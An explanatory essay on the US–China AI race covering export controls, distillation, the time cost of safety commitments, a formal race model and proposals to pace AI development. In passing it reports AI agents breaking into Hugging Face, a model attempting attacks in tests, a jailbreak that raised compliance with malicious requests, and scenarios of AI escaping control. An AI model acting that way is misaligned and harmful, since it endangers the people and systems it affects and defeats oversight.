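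The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, argues that copying doesn't explain much. Before K3.1 Pro came out, American labs had strengthened their defenses against copying, and the model improved anyway. Moonshot credits K3's progress to its own changes in model design. This is decent evidence that Moonshot can make progress without fresh copying, but it doesn't settle where K3's abilities came from. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training, so it would have inherited any abilities K3 gained from copying.

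### What chip limits do to the gap

The United States leads China much more clearly in computing power than in model scores. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a shortage of chips is the main thing holding Chinese labs back. Anthropic has a stake in this argument, because it competes with those labs and tighter chip limits would hurt them and not Anthropic. It cites an estimate that China's Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. By Anthropic's account, Chinese labs stay close by smuggling chips, renting them in data centers abroad and distilling American models. In one case, prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

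Anthropic describes two possible versions of 2028:

- Washington closes the loopholes, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. China matches the American models of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030, and democracies set the norms for AI in the meantime.
- Washington does not act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts AI to use faster than the United States does, sells cheap AI services to much of the world, and uses AI to strengthen its hacking and its repression at home.

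Anthropic says the 12 to 24 months may be possible but shows no calculation for it. The second scenario closely resembles the present, at least in the size of the gap. The harm in it comes from China using AI widely while close behind, so it does not require a Chinese lead. Anthropic has evidence for part of this, since the Chinese government already uses AI for censorship and for surveillance in Xinjiang. How much the harm would change if China gained or lost a few months is a matter of judgment. Anthropic also warns that a close race would push companies in both countries to skip prudent testing, and it does not propose weakening safeguards to pull ahead.

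When Anthropic published the paper in May, export law did not cover remote use of chips in foreign data centers. Since November 19, 2026, a rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double from about six months to a year or more if it loses this remote access entirely.

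### What safety work costs US labs

The clearest recent figure for a delay is OpenAI's two-week pause during Astra's development. OpenAI chose to pause, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, so its safety commitments did not cause all of the delay.

In April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Firefox's developers used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than they had fixed in all of 2025. Restricting a release reduces a company's sales, which leaves it somewhat less money for chips, but its researchers can keep using the model.

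The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had about six months with OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but only days with some newer models. Safety work can therefore take up a large part of a lead, but labs have already cut it a great deal under competitive pressure.

Governments have delayed releases less than one might expect from the debate over state laws. California's law sets no waiting period before a release. Federal examination of models is voluntary, so companies choose whether to wait for it.

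The total delay from the commitments is hard to establish because outsiders cannot see when a lab would have released a model without them. OpenAI's two weeks covered one kind of training, not Astra's whole schedule. As a rough calculation, suppose a lab needs 26 weeks for each generation of models and safety work adds two. A lead of 93 days, a little over 13 weeks, would then last six generations, or more than three years, even if the lab's Chinese rival never slowed down. If safety work added 26 weeks, the lead would be gone within one generation.

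The calculation probably exaggerates the loss in some ways, because a lab can test one model while it trains the next, and a rival that relies on copying also has to wait for the release. But progress is speeding up, so a two-week delay matters more than it used to. If Fedasiuk is right that the lead is only weeks, even two weeks matters a great deal. On the measurements above, however, two weeks is about 15% of the shortest lag and 6% of the longest.

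Safeguards can also make a model less useful, but many are filters and refusals added around a finished model, which leave its underlying ability intact. UK AISI and CAISI switched such safeguards off when they tested American models' hacking skills, and a lab can do the same for its own researchers or for a trusted government user. Filters also take computing power to run. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that its filters against help with chemical, biological and similar weapons raised the cost of running a model by about 24% and led the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests. Anthropic later developed a much cheaper version.

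### Do Chinese developers face any constraints?

Chinese law constrains the country's AI labs, although advocates of speed sometimes assume those labs can ignore safety. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on what it may produce, and those whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Much of this serves censorship. These requirements take up time that American developers do not have to spend, but they offer little protection against a model that helps someone make a weapon.

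More recent Chinese policy comes closer to the concerns in American safety frameworks. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, adds the risk of losing control of AI, and that officials have announced plans for a law covering AI's full life cycle. However, the framework is a policy document, and the law is still only planned.

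In December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, also signed voluntary commitments to test their models for serious risks and to be more open about them. Their record since then has been poor. Anthropic notes that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results, and none had published any on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. CAISI found that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in the July 2026 tests.

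Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, sees a change in Chinese developers' safety practices in recent months. She cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, apparently Chinese ones, which found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6%. But Tencent has since released an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes outside tests of severe risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek hired an outside group to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control, and Zhipu reviewed the security of its GLM 5.3 before releasing the weights in stages. Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed, although that also makes commercial sense.

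Moonshot went further with K3.1 Pro by giving up some of the model's ability. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%.

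Because of the cut, Moonshot also lost first place on that test to a domestic rival, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%. Moonshot gave up little elsewhere, and the released model scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Removing the material before training also suits an open-weight model better than adding filters, because anyone with the weights can strip filters out.

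Even so, the released model is far better at hacking than Kimi K3, which scored 33.3% on the same test. Anyone can now download the released model and try to train the missing skills back in.

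## Whether loosening would help: racing, security and a coordinated slowdown

Loosening safety commitments helps only if the time it saves outweighs the danger it adds. That time looks small so far. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, compared with a measured US lead over China of about three to eight months. The danger is harder to estimate because it depends partly on how rivals respond.

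### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so any increase in safety slows a team by the same amount. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

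Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, ranging from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and all choose the same safety level s. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se, so the team expects to gain εse/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, so it expects to lose ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, they keep full safety.

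"Racing to the Precipice" models teams that compete to build the first advanced AI and can move faster by skimping on safety. Suppose that no team knows how capable it or its rivals are, and that dropping all precautions would just make up for the largest possible gap in capability (µ = 1 in the paper). Two fully hostile teams, each of which considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, then take only half of the possible precautions and run a 50% risk of disaster. With five such teams, the risk is 80%. If the enmity between two teams falls by half, they take full precautions, which eliminates the risk in the model.

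If the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The more capable team always wins in this version, but it has to reduce its safety if the other team is close behind. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a bigger lead can therefore be safer, and it would gain nothing by cutting safety below that level.

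In the model, the race has a single finish line and only the winner's safety matters, whereas real labs release new AI systems every few months and a lab in second place can also cause a disaster. The model also assumes that safety precautions set a team back a lot in the race. When differences in capability affect who wins much more than cutting corners does (a high µ), teams have little reason to skimp on safety. The real race is probably closer to that case, because the US has a large advantage in chips.

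### Weighing the gain against the danger

An invented example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, a Chinese lead without a catastrophe as a loss of 0.5, and an American lead without one as no loss. If US labs keep their commitments, China has a 20% chance of taking the lead. The chance of catastrophe is 5% under an American lead and 10% under a Chinese lead. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 0.150.

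| Case | Chance that China leads | Catastrophe after a US lead | Catastrophe after a Chinese lead | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US labs keep their commitments | 20% | 5% | 10% | 0.150 |
| US labs loosen | 15% | 8% | 10% | 0.1505 |
| US labs loosen and China cuts its safeguards too | 20% | 8% | 15% | 0.179 |
| US labs keep their commitments and export controls slow China | 15% | 5% | 10% | 0.125 |

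With these numbers, loosening leaves the loss roughly unchanged even if China does not respond. If the harm from a Chinese lead is 0.8 instead of 0.5, loosening reduces the loss from 0.204 to 0.191. If the harm is 0.2, loosening raises the loss from 0.096 to 0.110. The result depends just as much on how much speed loosening gains. If it lowers China's chance of leading by only one point, to 19%, the loss rises to 0.169. The short delays that labs have reported make a small gain more likely than a large one.

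China's response can outweigh all of this. If China cuts its own safeguards and regains its 20% chance, loosening makes things worse unless a Chinese lead would be worse than a catastrophe. Advocates of loosening can reply that Chinese labs have few safeguards left to cut, but that reply is weaker than it was a year ago because some of those labs have since begun publishing safety tests and removing dangerous material from training data.

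### How much harm a Chinese lead would do

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", and gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI, which American companies are working to prevent. Even if they avoided that, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The first reason is in some tension with the essay's call for a slowdown, which is based partly on an American company losing control of its agents.

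In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that "lead" is too vague to support the second. Drones also require factories, minerals and engineers, and a better model gives military power only if the other side cannot counter what it does. He also cites a warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or sabotage American AI if it thought the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage. The example above leaves out that risk because it sets the harm from a safe American lead at zero. A Chinese lead could still be harmful, but for these reasons a few months' difference in test scores is a poor measure of the harm.

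Others have drawn very different conclusions from the same rivalry:

- The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed in November 2024 a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level general AI first.
- *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that such a program would invite sabotage, because rival powers would not accept one country's dominance.
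- *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, imagines China stealing an American model's weights. In one of its two endings, fear of losing the race leads the Americans to press on with an AI they have reason to distrust, and it kills humanity.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, expects superhuman AI built with current methods to kill everyone regardless of who builds it, and wants an international halt.
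- Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute calls the competition a "suicide race" for much the same reason.

If MIRI and Tegmark are right, it hardly matters which country leads. With a 90% chance of catastrophe under either country, lowering China's chance of leading by five percentage points would reduce the expected loss by only 0.0025.

### Buying time with export controls

A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that he preferred to rely heavily on slowing China down. He accepted that China would overtake the United States if American labs simply slowed down. But if export controls put the United States two years ahead, he argued, its labs could spend perhaps six months of that time making their models safe and still lead. Speeding up would leave less time for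 safety work.

A quarter of a two-year lead is six months, and a quarter of a 12-month lead is three months. The shortest measured lag is 93 days. A quarter of that is about three weeks, which would be long enough for OpenAI's two-week pause but not for a long research program. In the example, controls that lower China's chance of being ahead to 15% reduce the expected loss to 0.125, because they do not make American models more dangerous.

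In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Amodei concedes that China will probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but he expects the critical period for AI to come by 2030 at the latest. Their companies have opposite commercial interests in the controls. Even if Huang is right about the long run, a delay of a few years would give American labs the time that loosening is supposed to gain them.

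In the race model, controls can lower the leader's safety level because they can increase enmity as well as the lead. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, its safety level is 0.4. If controls raise the lead to 0.3 but also raise enmity to 0.9, its safety level falls to 0.33. Controls work best as an alternative to loosening if they slow China without persuading Beijing that it has to win whatever the consequences.

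### Protecting the lead from theft

A lab that loosens its safeguards to move faster gains little over China if Chinese spies can copy the result. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, warning that American labs were not protecting their model weights or research secrets well enough to keep them from China. He accepted that tighter security might slow a lab by about 10%, and that no lab wants to slow down alone. But he argued that the country would do better to keep 90% of its progress to itself than to move at full speed and have China copy everything.

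RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, from bribing employees to breaking into the computers that hold them. It recommended keeping weights on fewer machines, limiting who can reach them and planning for insider threats. China would still need chips to run a stolen model widely and to train the next one, but the theft could erase a US lead of several months overnight.

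Labs can also loosen their security commitments, as Anthropic already has. A lab that cut security to move faster would weaken its defense against the rival it was trying to beat, so competition with China is a reason to keep these commitments and probably to strengthen them. This argument does not apply to other safeguards, such as refusing to help users make weapons, because they do not keep spies out.

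### The call to slow down

In 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that nobody had evidence of danger strong enough to make two superpowers slow down. By September 2026, after AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, he wanted to try to get them to slow down. In an essay that month he proposed pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them how dangerous behavior arises.

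The essay sets out three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all.

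*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three competitors endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed that pacing was needed, and Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman had also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

David Sacks, a former AI official in the Trump White House, replied that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies that helped write them. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) reports that President Trump posted that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy also argues that mandatory testing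 and the power to recall models would hurt American open-weight models, a field where China is already ahead. Huang had rejected Amodei's general outlook a year earlier, saying safe development should happen in the open.

Beijing objected too. Amodei's essay also called for Washington to keep chips from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Amodei can answer that democracies need a lead to slow down first safely, but this understandably does not appeal to Beijing.

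Critics in both countries suspected the companies' motives. *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), in China's state-run Global Times, pointed to Anthropic's planned stock market listing and its enormous purchases of computing power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a race to the bottom was dangerous but did not think the industry should police itself, especially under the leading company's guidance. These are good reasons to want outside enforcement, but they don't show that the danger is invented. Sacks's demand that companies act alone would leave them even freer to decide what counts as slowing down.

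### Slowing alone

If other American labs are also ahead of China, a single American lab can slow down without giving China the lead. The lab would lose customers and influence, but the country would lose little. Competition with China is therefore a weak argument against one lab being cautious, unless that lab is far ahead of the other American labs.

Commercial rivalry is the bigger obstacle to a coordinated slowdown. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each company would accept a slowdown but fears that rivals will exploit it. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint.

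Anthropic took the first of Amodei's steps on its own in October, when it gave six evaluators from METR employee-like access. The company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. This access makes Anthropic's promises easier to check but does not by itself slow AI development.

### Slowing together within the United States

A joint slowdown would remove the fear of losing to another American lab, but it would use up the lead over China. If American labs worked at half speed while a Chinese lab continued at full speed, a lead of 93 days would last about six months. Amodei acknowledges this limit. The extra year he hopes for would use up a full year of lead, which is more than any published estimate, so it would require either much tighter export controls or China's cooperation. American labs could slow down for longer if they have much better unreleased models, or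 if Chinese labs depend on copying American ones and would slow down with them.

Antitrust law is another obstacle, since competitors who agree to limit their products may break it even if their aim is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defense from an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. A law setting the same limits for every company would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another.

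The White House chose voluntary oversight without a slowdown. On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The Accord is at least some evidence that competing with China doesn't rule out safety commitments, since an administration determined to win the race asked for more of them.

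In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and wider powers to pace development. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He also opposes broad preemption and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

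In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. But he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks a race to match them would not be enough.

### Slowing with China

An agreement with China could provide more time than the American lead allows. Amodei describes several versions. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require both countries to test models before release, and the hardest would limit how fast AI may improve itself. He compares this last one to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

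The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, though about much less than a coordinated slowdown. They held a first AI dialogue within their trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). On November 11, Bessent said the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). An incident channel could keep a runaway AI from being mistaken for a deliberate attack, but it does not limit what either country builds.

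Limits would require each side to check on the other. Missile silos show up in satellite photographs, but a data center looks much the same from above whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need to know:

- where the advanced chips are, including smuggled ones and those China makes itself;
- what the large clusters of chips are doing, perhaps from tamper-resistant records that reveal the size of a training run without exposing the model;
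- how quickly AI is improving itself inside the labs, which probably requires people on site, since a better training method may need no extra chips.

Neither country has agreed to anything like this, and each would worry that the other's inspectors were spies. The think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare ways to verify compliance. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

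Verification has to be quick, but it doesn't have to be perfect. If both countries promised to work at half speed and China secretly continued at full speed, the United States would have about six months to notice and respond before losing a 93-day lead, or two years before losing a one-year lead.
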